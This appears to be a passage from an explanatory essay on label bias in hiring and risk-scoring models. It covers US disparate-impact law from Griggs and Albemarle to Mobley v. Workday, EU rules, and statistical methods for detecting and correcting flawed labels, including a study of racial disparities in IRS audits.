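Gao and colleagues also tested three of these four models in their hiring experiment. Llama 3.3 70B favoured women, and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant difference between the sexes. A model can therefore pass a test for discrimination in hiring and still advise women to ask for less money.

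It is unclear why the models give different advice. They may have learned from text in which women earn less. A lower figure could then be a fair prediction of what a woman will be offered but bad advice about what to request. The experiments show unequal treatment but not a construct gap, because they do not measure what each person's work is worth. The advice could later widen the gap in income labels if women ask for less and employers pay them less for the same work. Born and colleagues note that researchers would need to track what people do with the advice to establish such effects.

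## When a measure of merit must be justified in court

Long before anyone trained a model on supervisors' ratings, employers used them to defend hiring tests, and American courts had to decide whether the ratings were good enough evidence. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held unanimously that an employer can break this law without intending to discriminate. Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general ability tests for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black people than White people, although employees who had never met the requirements were doing the same jobs well.

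Lawyers use the term disparate impact when a practice applies the same rule to everyone but excludes one group more often without sufficient reason. The U.S. Supreme Court summarised how such a case proceeds in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). The applicants have to show that a test selects people in a racial pattern significantly different from that of the applicant pool. The employer then has to prove that the test is related to the job. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still try to show that another method would meet the employer's needs with less effect on their group.

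### Albemarle's proof

Albemarle ran a paper mill with about 650 workers in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina. Until 1964, only White people could work in its skilled "lines of progression", ladders of jobs that workers climbed as they gained experience. After that, it let Black workers transfer if they passed the Beta, a test of nonverbal intelligence, and the Wonderlic, a test of verbal skill, but few passed. The company had taken its Wonderlic pass mark of 18 from a national norm, without checking whether the score was related to performance in the mill's jobs. Several White workers who already held senior jobs couldn't pass either, with Wonderlic scores as low as 8.

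Four months before the trial, Albemarle hired an industrial psychologist to show that the tests were job-related. He spent half a day at the mill and designed a study, which company officials ran without him. It covered 105 workers, four of them Black, in ten groups of jobs near the top of the skilled lines. Two supervisors, who did not know the test scores, compared the workers in each group and decided who "did a better job than the person they were rating against". The psychologist checked whether higher scores went with higher rankings. Scores on the Beta correlated significantly with the rankings in three of the ten groups, and scores on at least one version of the Wonderlic did so in seven. The company required applicants to pass both tests, but that combination correlated significantly with the rankings in only two groups.

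The trial court accepted the study, but the Supreme Court did not. Each group contained several jobs, and nobody had told the supervisors what doing a better job meant. One supervisor might have considered speed and another safety. The Court saw no way to know which criteria the supervisors had used, whether they had used the same ones, or whether any of them had applied stable criteria.

Albemarle had to prove that the tests were related to the job, and the supervisors' rankings couldn't prove it because nobody could tell what they measured. The Court therefore didn't need to find that the supervisors were prejudiced, and it made no such finding. The burden of proof lets courts decide cases in which the data would look the same whether or not there is a construct gap. The employer loses if a test has already excluded one group more often and nobody can tell whether the gap exists.

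Albemarle's study has the same structure as an ordinary machine-learning evaluation, with the tests as the model and the supervisors' rankings as the labels. A developer who reports that a hiring model accurately predicts performance ratings has shown what the psychologist tried to show, usually with far more data. More data would not have satisfied the Court, because the instructions given to the supervisors would have been just as vague if they had ranked 10,000 workers.

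The Court had other objections that apply to models too. Albemarle used the tests for jobs it had not studied, without analysing what skills any of the jobs required. This is a serious problem for a vendor that sells one model to hundreds of employers. The study also looked mostly at senior jobs, while Albemarle used the tests to screen people for junior ones, so even a good measure of senior work could have been the wrong label. Finally, the study's sample was unrepresentative, which is a different problem from a construct gap. It tested experienced workers, nearly all of them White, while the applicants were younger and often Black.

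Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but worried that very strict standards would make validation so expensive that employers would turn to informal quotas. Software has since removed almost all the expense of computing correlations, but it has done less to reduce the expense of working out what each job requires, the step Albemarle skipped.

### A useless test that passes validation

If ratings are biased, a test can correlate with them even when it measures nothing relevant to the job. Suppose a mill has 100 White and 100 Black workers, and half of each group are good at their jobs. A test unrelated to the work favours people who went to better schools, so 60 of the White workers and 20 of the Black workers pass. The supervisors underrate Black workers, and their ratings put 70 White and 30 Black workers in the top half. Within each group, the ratings are unrelated to the test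 results.

| | Ranked in the top half | Ranked in the bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 48 (42 White, 6 Black) | 32 (18 White, 14 Black) |
| Failed the test | 52 (28 White, 24 Black) | 68 (12 White, 56 Black) |

Albemarle's psychologist used the phi coefficient, which measures the correlation between two yes-or-no variables on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is

φ = (48 × 68 − 32 × 52) / √(80 × 120 × 100 × 100) ≈ 0.16.

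Among workers who passed, 60% are in the top half, compared with 43% of those who failed. With 200 workers, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong only about twice in a hundred trials, so the test would count as valid by the psychologist's standard. But the whole correlation comes from race. Whether they passed or failed, White workers have a 70% chance of being in the top half and Black workers have a 30% chance.

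In 1975, guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, already told employers to report results separately for minority and other workers wherever feasible. Separate results would reveal the problem with this test, but they would not reveal every bad label. If a test did measure skill, but supervisors lowered every Black worker's rating by the same amount, test scores would still correlate with ratings within both groups. A model that learned from those ratings and could infer race would still score Black workers too low.

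Because 101 of the 105 workers were White, Albemarle's own correlations can't have arisen in the way this example describes, and they were very weak evidence about Black applicants.

### The federal rule on biased ratings

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies replaced two conflicting sets of rules with the *Uniform guidelines on employee selection procedures*. NILG (2025), a group representing federal contractors, summarises the three types of study an employer can use to defend a test under these Guidelines. A criterion-related study shows that scores predict important elements of job performance. A content study shows that the test is a fair sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a trait that matters for success in the job.

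Industrial psychologists use "criterion" for what machine-learning researchers call a label. The section on criteria, in the copy from the Department of Labor, deals directly with label bias. Employers should first review the job to find out which behaviours or results matter. They should consider possible bias both when they choose a measure of performance and when they apply it. Because supervisors' opinions can be biased, employers should carefully develop the rating method and the instructions to raters. They should also look for anything that would unfairly alter a group's scores, particularly when groups differ significantly in measured performance.

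The Guidelines allow employers to use production rates, errors, lateness, absences or length of service without a full job analysis if they show that these matter for the job. Such records leave less room for a supervisor's opinion, but they can still have a construct gap. For example, an employer that treats absences as a measure of commitment will probably underrate parents who stay home with sick children.

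Under a rule of thumb in the Guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The hypothetical model that predicts income perfectly selects 42% of men and 27% of women, so women's rate is 64% of men's, well below four fifths. An employer who used the model would have to defend it. Even with a perfect correlation with income, the defence should fail unless the employer could also show that income measures performance in the job.

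### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent American case about hiring software has not yet reached these questions. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells personnel software, in 2023. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports his claim that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. He says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*).

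Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco allowed most of an expanded version of the case to proceed. Lin held that California's anti-discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters in California. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure for adding it. The plaintiffs also allege discrimination against Black people, women and people over 40.

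The ruling decided which claims can proceed without deciding whether they are true. It also leaves open what the software learned to predict, and any construct gap depends largely on that. If Workday trained it on recruiters' past choices, the labels could contain the recruiters' prejudices. If it used later performance ratings, the plaintiffs could ask what the Court asked about Albemarle's rankings. The software might instead compare the skills on a résumé with those in a job advertisement, without learning from past outcomes. The dispute would then be whether a close match shows that someone can do the job.

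Workday denies the claims. It says that its tools do not make hiring decisions and look only at qualifications, "not protected traits like race, age, or disability". But a model that does not take race as an input can still use other features that reveal it, and training on a biased label can lead the model to do so. The company also says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. In Albemarle, the Court said that judges should examine studies "with great care" when an interested party controls them during a lawsuit. Anyone examining Workday's tests would want to know what the company compared the predictions with.

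Claims Journal notes that there have been few lawsuits of this kind, possibly because many applicants don't know that an employer used AI. The employer's burden of proof doesn't help applicants who never find out.

### Less federal enforcement

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order did not repeal the disparate-impact law that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, and workers can still sue without the government's help.

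The EEOC has since withdrawn or proposed to withdraw several of the tools it used. In July 2026 it voted 2–1 to end a requirement, dating from 1966, that larger private employers report the demographic make-up of their workforce each year. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, report that the proposal still needed public comment and final approval. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups replied that the agency would lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination.

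In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). That guidance relied heavily on disparate impact, since arrest and conviction rates differ by race. In November the EEOC also stopped requiring federal agencies to report their own workforce data by race, national origin and sex (Weinberg, 2026, *News & Commentary*).

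Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House a plan to rescind decades-old guidelines, very probably the Uniform Guidelines, that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination in hiring. If they are rescinded, employers will still have to prove job-relatedness under Title VII, but judges will have less official guidance on what counts as proof. In Albemarle, the Court gave the EEOC's earlier guidelines "great deference" and used them to evaluate the company's study.

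Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, explains that in the annual workforce reports, companies count men, women and members of each racial and ethnic group in ten broad job categories. The reports cannot reveal a construct gap by themselves because they contain nothing about how well anyone works. But they can show that a company employs unusually few women in a category, which often leads someone to ask how the company measures merit.

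### Data duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on developers that apply before anyone sues. It classifies software for recruiting and evaluating workers as high-risk. Under Article 10, the data for such a system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination.

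None of this would necessarily reveal that an accurate record measures the wrong thing. Kristine Bartlett's payslips, for example, contained no errors. A less noticed part of Article 10 comes closer by requiring developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent, which is similar to the measurement model that Jacobs and Wallach recommend. The Act does not require developers to prove these assumptions in the way Albemarle had to, but a regulator can at least check them once they are written down.

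These duties were due to apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### Correcting an error or favouring a group

An employer that finds that its ratings understate women's work may hesitate to correct them because the correction takes sex into account. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues argue in *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) that, under EU law, such a correction is often a way to avoid discrimination rather than special treatment.

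EU law bans indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. It also limits positive action, which means favouring a disadvantaged group to redress inequality. The EU's Court of Justice has been strict about such preferences in hiring. In *Kalanke*, it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because a man's individual circumstances could still outweigh the preference. In *Abrahamsson*, it rejected a policy that let a university hire a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

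All these rulings depend on knowing who is better qualified. Weerts and colleagues imagine a model that scores a woman at 0.90 and a man at 0.92. If the scores are right, hiring the woman gives her a preference, which may be lawful only if the two count as equally qualified. But if there is good evidence that the training labels led the model to score her 0.03 too low, her correct score is 0.93, and hiring the man would repeat the error. Weerts and colleagues reason that if a biased evaluator's decision is discriminatory, a model that reproduces it is discriminatory too.

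This seems right when the evidence concerns a particular person's score. Usually, though, the evidence shows only that women's ratings are too low on average. Adding 0.03 to every woman's score would undercorrect some women's scores and give other women an unearned advantage. Weerts and colleagues therefore prefer a different target variable, or other data that measure the construct better. They warn that equalising selection rates can overcorrect if the groups' qualifications really differ.

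The legal distinction depends on whether women's lower ratings are wrong or reflect less experience caused by unequal opportunities. An employer can more easily justify a disparity that comes from unequal experience, and measures to offset it may count as positive action. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone can't show which explanation is right, so evidence has to come from outside the dataset. Research on access to care can provide such evidence for medical costs.

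Weerts and colleagues give the example of an employer who bases new employees' salaries on their previous salaries in an industry with a gender pay gap, which could be indirect discrimination. A 2023 EU directive also bars employers from asking applicants about their pay history. But equal-pay law compares women with men who do equal work or work of equal value, normally where a single source, such as one employer, sets both groups' pay. It therefore may not cover low pay across whole sectors such as health care, even if that pay understates what the work contributes.

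In the United States, by contrast, Title VII has barred employers since 1991 from altering employment test results or using different cutoffs based on race or sex. An employer would therefore take a serious legal risk by adding points to women's scores, even to correct a known error. Replacing a bad label for everyone is safer. In June 2026 the EEOC withdrew decades-old guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans because it considered the guidance inconsistent with Title VII, as Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance* reports.

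In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court considered how much evidence an employer needs to discard test results because of a racial disparity. The city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Court held that the difference in scores was not enough to justify this. The city needed a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would be liable for disparate impact if it used the results, for example because the exam was not job-related.

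## Testing a label and correcting for its errors

An organisation that suspects that a label is flawed needs stronger evidence than New Haven had, and then a way to correct the label without adding a new error. It can't detect a construct gap from features, groups and labels alone, so every method also requires either a further measurement or an assumption about how the errors arise.

### A test for scores that predict the wrong thing

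In January 2026 Amanda Coston, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a test of discriminant validity in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. The tester chooses at least one acceptable stand-in for the construct, such as a law student's grades, and one outcome that the algorithm's score should not be predicting, such as race. A valid score may still predict race somewhat, because unequal schooling links race to grades. The test therefore compares how well the score predicts grades with how well it predicts race.

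With one acceptable outcome, the procedure has three steps:

1. Convert the score into a probability of each outcome separately, using people set aside for this purpose.
2. For everyone else, calculate a loss for each outcome, which is a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from what actually happened.
3. Use a standard statistical test to check whether the loss is reliably smaller for the acceptable outcome.

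With several acceptable outcomes, the tester ranks all the losses for each person and checks whether the forbidden outcome tends to have the largest.

Whoever defends the score bears the burden of proof, as the employer did in Albemarle. The test's null hypothesis is that the score predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as an acceptable one. Rejecting it is evidence for the score, but failing to reject it is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small. The test assumes that the acceptable outcomes reflect the construct better than the forbidden one does.

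Coston tried the test on a model that uses admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a law student's first-year grades will be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which it predicted less accurately than all three acceptable outcomes for 45.7% of students. It did not pass for race, which it predicted more accurately than all three for 91% of students.

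The 91% figure is less striking than it looks because the loss also depends on how common an outcome is. In this dataset, 93% of students are White, so if a score contained no information, step 1 would give every student a 93% probability of being White. The loss for a White student would then be −ln 0.93, or about 0.07. For first-year grades, with half the students above the median, the loss would be −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. So an uninformative score would also make race the best-predicted outcome for about 93% of students, provided that fewer than 93% passed the bar exam.

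A measure that does not depend on base rates still supports Coston's concern about the model. The model ranks a randomly chosen White student above a randomly chosen non-White student 89% of the time, but it ranks a randomly chosen student with above-median first-year grades above one with lower grades only 63% of the time, although it was trained to predict those grades.

Coston also tested the COMPAS risk scores, with re-arrest within two years as the acceptable outcome. The scores did not pass when the forbidden outcome was being under 25. They narrowly missed passing when the forbidden outcome was being Black, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.0250. A slightly larger sample might have let them pass, but passing would not have made arrests a good measure of crime, as Coston points out.

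The hypothetical model that predicts income perfectly shows the same weakness in the test. With sex as the forbidden outcome, the model would pass easily because its loss on income is zero, yet it misses 160 of the 400 high-contributing women. The test can detect a score that mostly tracks group membership, but not a label that understates one group's contribution.

### How much label error a fairness finding can survive

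An auditor who can't find out how many labels are wrong can still work out how many would have to be wrong to overturn a finding. Fawkes, Fishman and colleagues give a general method for this in *The Fragility of Fairness*, using only each person's group, label and predicted outcome. The auditor draws a causal diagram that includes the errors and sets a limit δ on the share of wrong labels. A computer then finds the lowest and highest values of a fairness measure that fit both the data and the limit. The auditor repeats this with larger values of δ until the range is too wide to be useful.

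The perfect model of income selects 420 men and 270 women. If up to 100 of the 2,000 labels (5%) misstate who is a high contributor, the worst case for women is that 100 of the women the model rejected are high contributors. The model then selects 270 of 370 high-contributing women (73%) and all the high-contributing men. In the worst case for men, it selects 420 of 520 high-contributing men (81%) and all the high-contributing women. The true difference could therefore be anything from 27 points against women to 19 points against men, even though the difference measured on the label is zero.

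Extra assumptions narrow the range. Fawkes and colleagues show this with COMPAS, where the recorded outcome is again a proxy for committing a crime. They first assume that everyone recorded as reoffending did so, so the only errors are unrecorded crimes. If they also assume that a crime's chance of going unrecorded does not depend on the offender's features, the data determine the false negative rate exactly. Blum and Stangl's theorem relies on much the same assumption, which is a strong one because police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others. Fawkes and colleagues recommend beginning with as few assumptions as possible, so that analysts can see which ones the result depends on and avoid the false sense of security that an unrealistic assumption can give.

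They also ran the analysis on 14 common fairness datasets, with three types of model trained to satisfy various fairness criteria. Small amounts of bias were often enough to make a fairness check uninformative. The most fragile criteria were those that compare how often selected people turn out to be qualified, and demographic parity was the most robust. When they allowed up to 5% of the labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing from the data, the upper bound on unfairness for an equalised-odds model on the Adult dataset reached the highest value the measure can take.

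These bounds are worst cases, and real errors seldom fall in the most damaging pattern. Demographic parity is robust largely because it ignores the labels, so its robustness is a weak reason to prefer it. The method's main limitation is that it requires a value for δ but doesn't estimate one. If nobody knows whether 1% or 15% of the labels are wrong, the analysis gives a conclusion for each figure but doesn't show which one applies.

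### A better label: the case of American tax audits

The most direct correction is to train on a label closer to the construct, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they replaced costs with illness. This requires a suitable sample of people for whom that label has been recorded. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, has such a sample because it audits roughly 14,000 randomly chosen taxpayers a year and checks their returns almost line by line.

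*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025) used 71,878 of these random audits to study how the IRS selects people for ordinary audits. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood. They then estimated the racial difference in audit rates with two methods, one that tends to understate it and one that tends to overstate it. They checked both tendencies against voter records that include race.

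In the returns for 2014, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited. Much of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers based on their earnings and children. The IRS selects most of these audits by computer, without using race.

The agency's main programme for auditing EITC claimants looks for overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. It could instead look for the total tax that people failed to report, whatever the source. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate both policies, each time selecting the same share of claimants as the IRS did.

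| Basis for selecting EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The two rows based on actual amounts describe an ideal case in which selection uses the result of every audit, known in advance. Changing the label reverses the direction of the disparity in both the ideal and the realistic case.

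The reason is that different errors produce the largest amounts under each label. The EITC was worth at most $6,143 in 2014, while there is no limit on how much income a person can fail to report. The largest sums come from people with substantial business income who report so little of it that they seem to qualify for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Large overclaims of credits usually come from claiming a child who does not meet the rules. Audits found this error on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants'. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure partly explains the difference, because people cannot claim an unmarried partner's child under the rules, even if they help support the child.

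A label can also record either whether a return contains any error or how many dollars are at stake. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022), a study of how audits fall across income groups, the IRS has historically used a model that predicts whether a taxpayer misreported. The choice between errors and dollars had no consistent effect on racial disparity. Predicting whether the amount would exceed $100, rather than the amount itself, raised the audit rate of Black claimants relative to others when the label was total underreporting, but lowered it when the label was overclaimed credits. An agency that switched from predicting errors to predicting dollars but still counted only credits could therefore have made the disparity worse.

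Overclaimed credits are a poor label if audits are meant to find unpaid tax, but a good one if the aim is to stop improper payments of credits, which have long been a political concern. Elzayn and colleagues describe the focus on credits as a policy decision and note that Congress does not require it.

The choice of label doesn't explain the whole disparity. An ideal selector aimed at overclaimed credits would still have produced a difference of 1.1 percentage points between Black and other claimants, compared with about 2 points in the agency's selection. Some of the rest may come from poor inputs. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a claimant is related to a child, and the father's name is missing for 53.6% of the children whom Black taxpayers claim, compared with 36.9% for other taxpayers.

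Acting on a better label can also cost more. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. If the agency targeted total underreporting, the share of audited returns with such income would rise from 3% to 93%. The additional tax found would exceed the additional cost, but Elzayn and colleagues expect the IRS would have to do fewer EITC audits, at least in the short term.

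The IRS accepted the main finding. In May 2023, its commissioner, Werfel, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency did not and would not consider race when selecting audits, but must act on evidence of unfair treatment. That September, the agency reported in a second letter (IRS, 2023) that its own research had confirmed the general findings. It promised to substantially reduce the number of mail audits focused on certain refundable credits. It had also changed how its risk scores use information about where children live, and was piloting two other ways of selecting EITC cases.

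Reducing the number of credit audits would narrow the racial difference in audit rates even if the label stayed the same, because fewer people would face them. In a letter on the Treasury's website, the Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024) called a new scoring system promising but could not tell from the available data whether it would fix the disparity.

### Combining several indicators

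When no single record is good enough, an analyst can combine several imperfect ones. A latent-variable model treats the construct as an unobserved number that affects all of them. For indicator j and group g,

Yⱼ = τⱼg + λⱼg × Y* + error.

The intercept τ is the indicator's level when the construct Y* is zero, and the loading λ is how much the indicator rises when Y* rises by one unit. The analyst estimates Y* from what the indicators have in common, giving more weight to the indicators that track Y* closely.

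The method depends on some of the indicators meaning the same thing in every group. If the construct averages μg in group g, then indicator j averages τⱼg + λⱼg × μg, where τⱼg is the intercept and λⱼg is the loading. Women can therefore average lower on an indicator because they average lower on the construct or because the indicator has a lower intercept for them, and both explanations fit the data equally well. An indicator with the same intercept and loading for men and women, called an anchor, can separate the two.

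Suppose women average half a point less than men on a standardised income scale but do equally well on a work sample. An analyst who uses the work sample as the anchor will conclude that women have the same merit as men and that income understates their merit. Now suppose supervisors also underrate women by half a point. An analyst who used the ratings as the anchor would conclude that women have less merit and that their incomes are about right. Adding more indicators with the same bias would make that conclusion look better supported.

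Boeschoten and colleagues applied this approach to the health-spending case. They found that predictions made fair by one proxy could still be unfair by another, and proposed using several proxies whose errors may differ between groups. *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness* (Kraus and Kern, 2024) builds on their work and compares two versions of the model. The first uses the same intercepts and loadings for everyone, which preserves differences between groups, while the second estimates these parameters separately for each group, which removes those differences from the resulting scores.

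In simulations with 1,000 people each, the shared version gave smaller prediction errors within groups and more accurate risk scores. An application to predicting health risks also supported it. But Kraus and Kern generated every indicator with the same formula for both groups, so the shared version's main assumption was true by design. The simulations show that erasing a real difference in health does harm, but not how the shared version would perform if costs understated one group's needs, as they did in the hospital data.

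Outside knowledge can sometimes replace the missing indicators. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) consider a survey that records who has been diagnosed with diabetes but not who has it. They treat severity as an unobserved number u. A person has diabetes if u is at least 0, but is diagnosed only if u passes a threshold t, which is higher for people without health insurance because they see doctors less often.

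For example, if an uninsured person's chance of a diagnosis is 12% and t is 0.5 on the model's logistic scale, the chance of having diabetes is about 18%. (This leaves out a small random term in the full model.) The survey can't determine t, because a higher threshold combined with more undiagnosed disease would produce the same answers. Mikhaeil and colleagues instead set t using public health research on how common diabetes is, and report more accurate and more equitable predictions than a model trained directly on diagnoses. Where such knowledge is weak, they recommend trying a range of thresholds, a form of sensitivity analysis.

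### Reweighting the data and constraining the model

Reweighting requires no new measurements. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2020), Jiang and Nachum assume that true labels exist and satisfy a fairness criterion, such as demographic parity, and that the recorded labels differ from them as little as possible, given how unfair the recorded labels are. For demographic parity, this means the bias multiplied the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. Counting the group's positive examples more heavily in training reverses the effect. Their algorithm trains a model, measures the remaining unfairness, adjusts the weights and repeats.

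In the Adult dataset, 10.9% of women and 30.4% of men earn more than $50,000, which gives odds of about 0.12 and 0.44. Equalising these odds would require counting each high-earning woman about 3.6 times. A woman whose education, job and hours gave her a 20% chance of a high income would have a 47% chance in the reweighted data.

That correction is right only if the bias had the assumed form. Suppose the bias had divided the odds by ten for women in care work and left women in engineering unaffected. The same weights would leave the carers' odds too low by a factor of nearly three and make the engineers' odds too high by a factor of 3.6. The weights also leave the order of the women's scores essentially unchanged, so a carer whom the label ranks too low among women would still be ranked too low.

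Constraints imposed during training depend on similar assumptions, either that the groups do not differ in the construct or that the label is correct. LAFTR, a 2018 method, trains a model against an adversary, a second model trained to predict a protected attribute from the first model's internal representation of each person. Training rewards the first model when those predictions are wrong.

In 2026 Coston applied the discriminant validity test to LAFTR, using the law school data and an adversary that guessed race. The predictions' correlation with race fell from 0.39 to 0.10, but their correlation with first-year grades also fell, from 0.22 to 0.16. The new model still failed the test for race, though it had appeared to pass before Coston converted its scores into separate probabilities for each outcome. Because 93% of the students were White, even a score with no information about race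 could fail this test, so the failure doesn't show how much of that information LAFTR left in.

### Leaving out features

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that giving a model an extra feature can make its predictions worse when the label is biased. Developers usually include every feature they have because they assume that extra information can't do harm. The paper compares a model that uses features X with one that also uses a feature Z. Both learn to predict the label Y, but the aim is to predict the construct Y*.

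Let D be the change in a person's prediction when the developer adds Z. The mean squared error in predicting the construct then changes by

E[D²] − 2 × E[D × Y*].

The first term measures how far Z moves the predictions and is never negative. The second measures whether Z moves them towards the construct. If Z raises the predictions of people who tend to have a lower Y* than others with the same X, then E[D × Y*] is negative and adding Z must increase the error.

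When the label is the construct, E[D × Y*] equals E[D²] and the error falls by E[D²], so extra features never increase it, as developers expect. In general, adding Z reduces the error only if E[D × Y*] is more than half of E[D²]. Roughly, a feature has to predict the construct more than half as strongly as it predicts the label.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain the theorem with arrests as the label and crime as the construct. In their example, two people have the same number of past arrests, but one is from a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other from a lightly policed one. The first person probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer crimes to get the same record where there are more police. That person is therefore less likely to commit another crime but may be more likely to be arrested again.

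Some invented figures show the effect. Each neighbourhood contains half the people, and everyone has the same record.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of another crime | 45% | 55% |
| Chance of another arrest | 30% | 20% |
| Prediction with neighbourhood | 30% | 20% |
| Prediction without neighbourhood | 25% | 25% |

Both models underestimate crime, since many crimes don't lead to arrest. But the model that uses the neighbourhood also ranks the two groups in the wrong order. D is +0.05 in one neighbourhood and −0.05 in the other, so E[D²] is 0.0025 and E[D × Y*] is −0.0025. Adding the neighbourhood increases the mean squared error by 0.0075.

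Nobody can observe E[D × Y*] without data on the construct. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the problem with 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county, for which they had records of later arrests but had to simulate later crimes. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of crime when they assumed that people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. Including it was better when they assumed that such people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Whether to include the neighbourhood therefore depended on an assumption about crime that the arrest records could not confirm.

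The health-spending case allows a better check, because its data include measures of illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future costs. They used a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. One model had 150 inputs, including demographic details and past costs. The other had only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients selected by each model had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of these high-need patients and selected more Black patients, regardless of the number of places in the programme.

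The smaller model did better even though it was still trained to predict the faulty label. Past costs help predict future costs partly because they reflect how easily a patient can get care, and a model without them has to rely on the patient's illnesses. The evidence is limited because the data are synthetic. The comparison also removed 22 inputs together, so it doesn't show which of them made the larger model worse.

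The 2025 experiments on Adult by Ceccon and colleagues and the 2026 admissions experiment with expert criteria suggest the same conclusion. In the tax study, Elzayn and colleagues removed six features from their model of overclaimed credits, all of them distributed very unevenly by race. The disparity fell substantially and performance stayed similar. They caution that the IRS might not get the same result, because their model only approximates the agency's.

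Dropping a feature also discards whatever it reveals about the construct. In the simulated example of crime and arrests, Mikhaeil and colleagues found that a measurement model could predict crime better than a model that left out the neighbourhood. Knowing how heavily the police patrol an area helps an analyst who can adjust the arrest record for it. But building the measurement model requires reliable knowledge of how crimes turn into arrests, while dropping the neighbourhood requires only a rough idea of how it is related to crime.

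### What the $50,000 label would need

If an employer wanted to use Adult to predict what people contribute at work, replacing the income label would require a second outcome for the same people, such as their output or a work sample marked by someone who doesn't know their sex. Neither Adult nor the rebuilt version includes such an outcome.

Unequal access to schools, jobs and childcare affects education, occupation and weekly hours. If a latent-variable model used these as extra indicators of merit, what they have in common with income may be advantage as much as merit. The employer would need at least one indicator known to mean the same for men and women, and no column in the Adult dataset clearly does.

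The employer could justify counting each high-earning woman 3.6 times only if it knew that the men and women in the data contribute equally and that unequal treatment reduced every woman's odds by the same factor. Adult contains no evidence for either claim. The first could be false even if men and women in general have equal ability, because Becker's filter left out people without paid work, and the women who remain may differ from the women it excluded.

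Relationship status is the obvious feature to drop, because "husband" and "wife" reveal sex. If husbands contribute no more than other people with the same education, occupation and hours, the theorem implies that dropping it will usually improve predictions of contribution. If husbands do contribute more, perhaps because a wife at home lets them concentrate on their jobs, dropping it could make the predictions worse. To find out, the employer would need data on contribution for at least a small sample.

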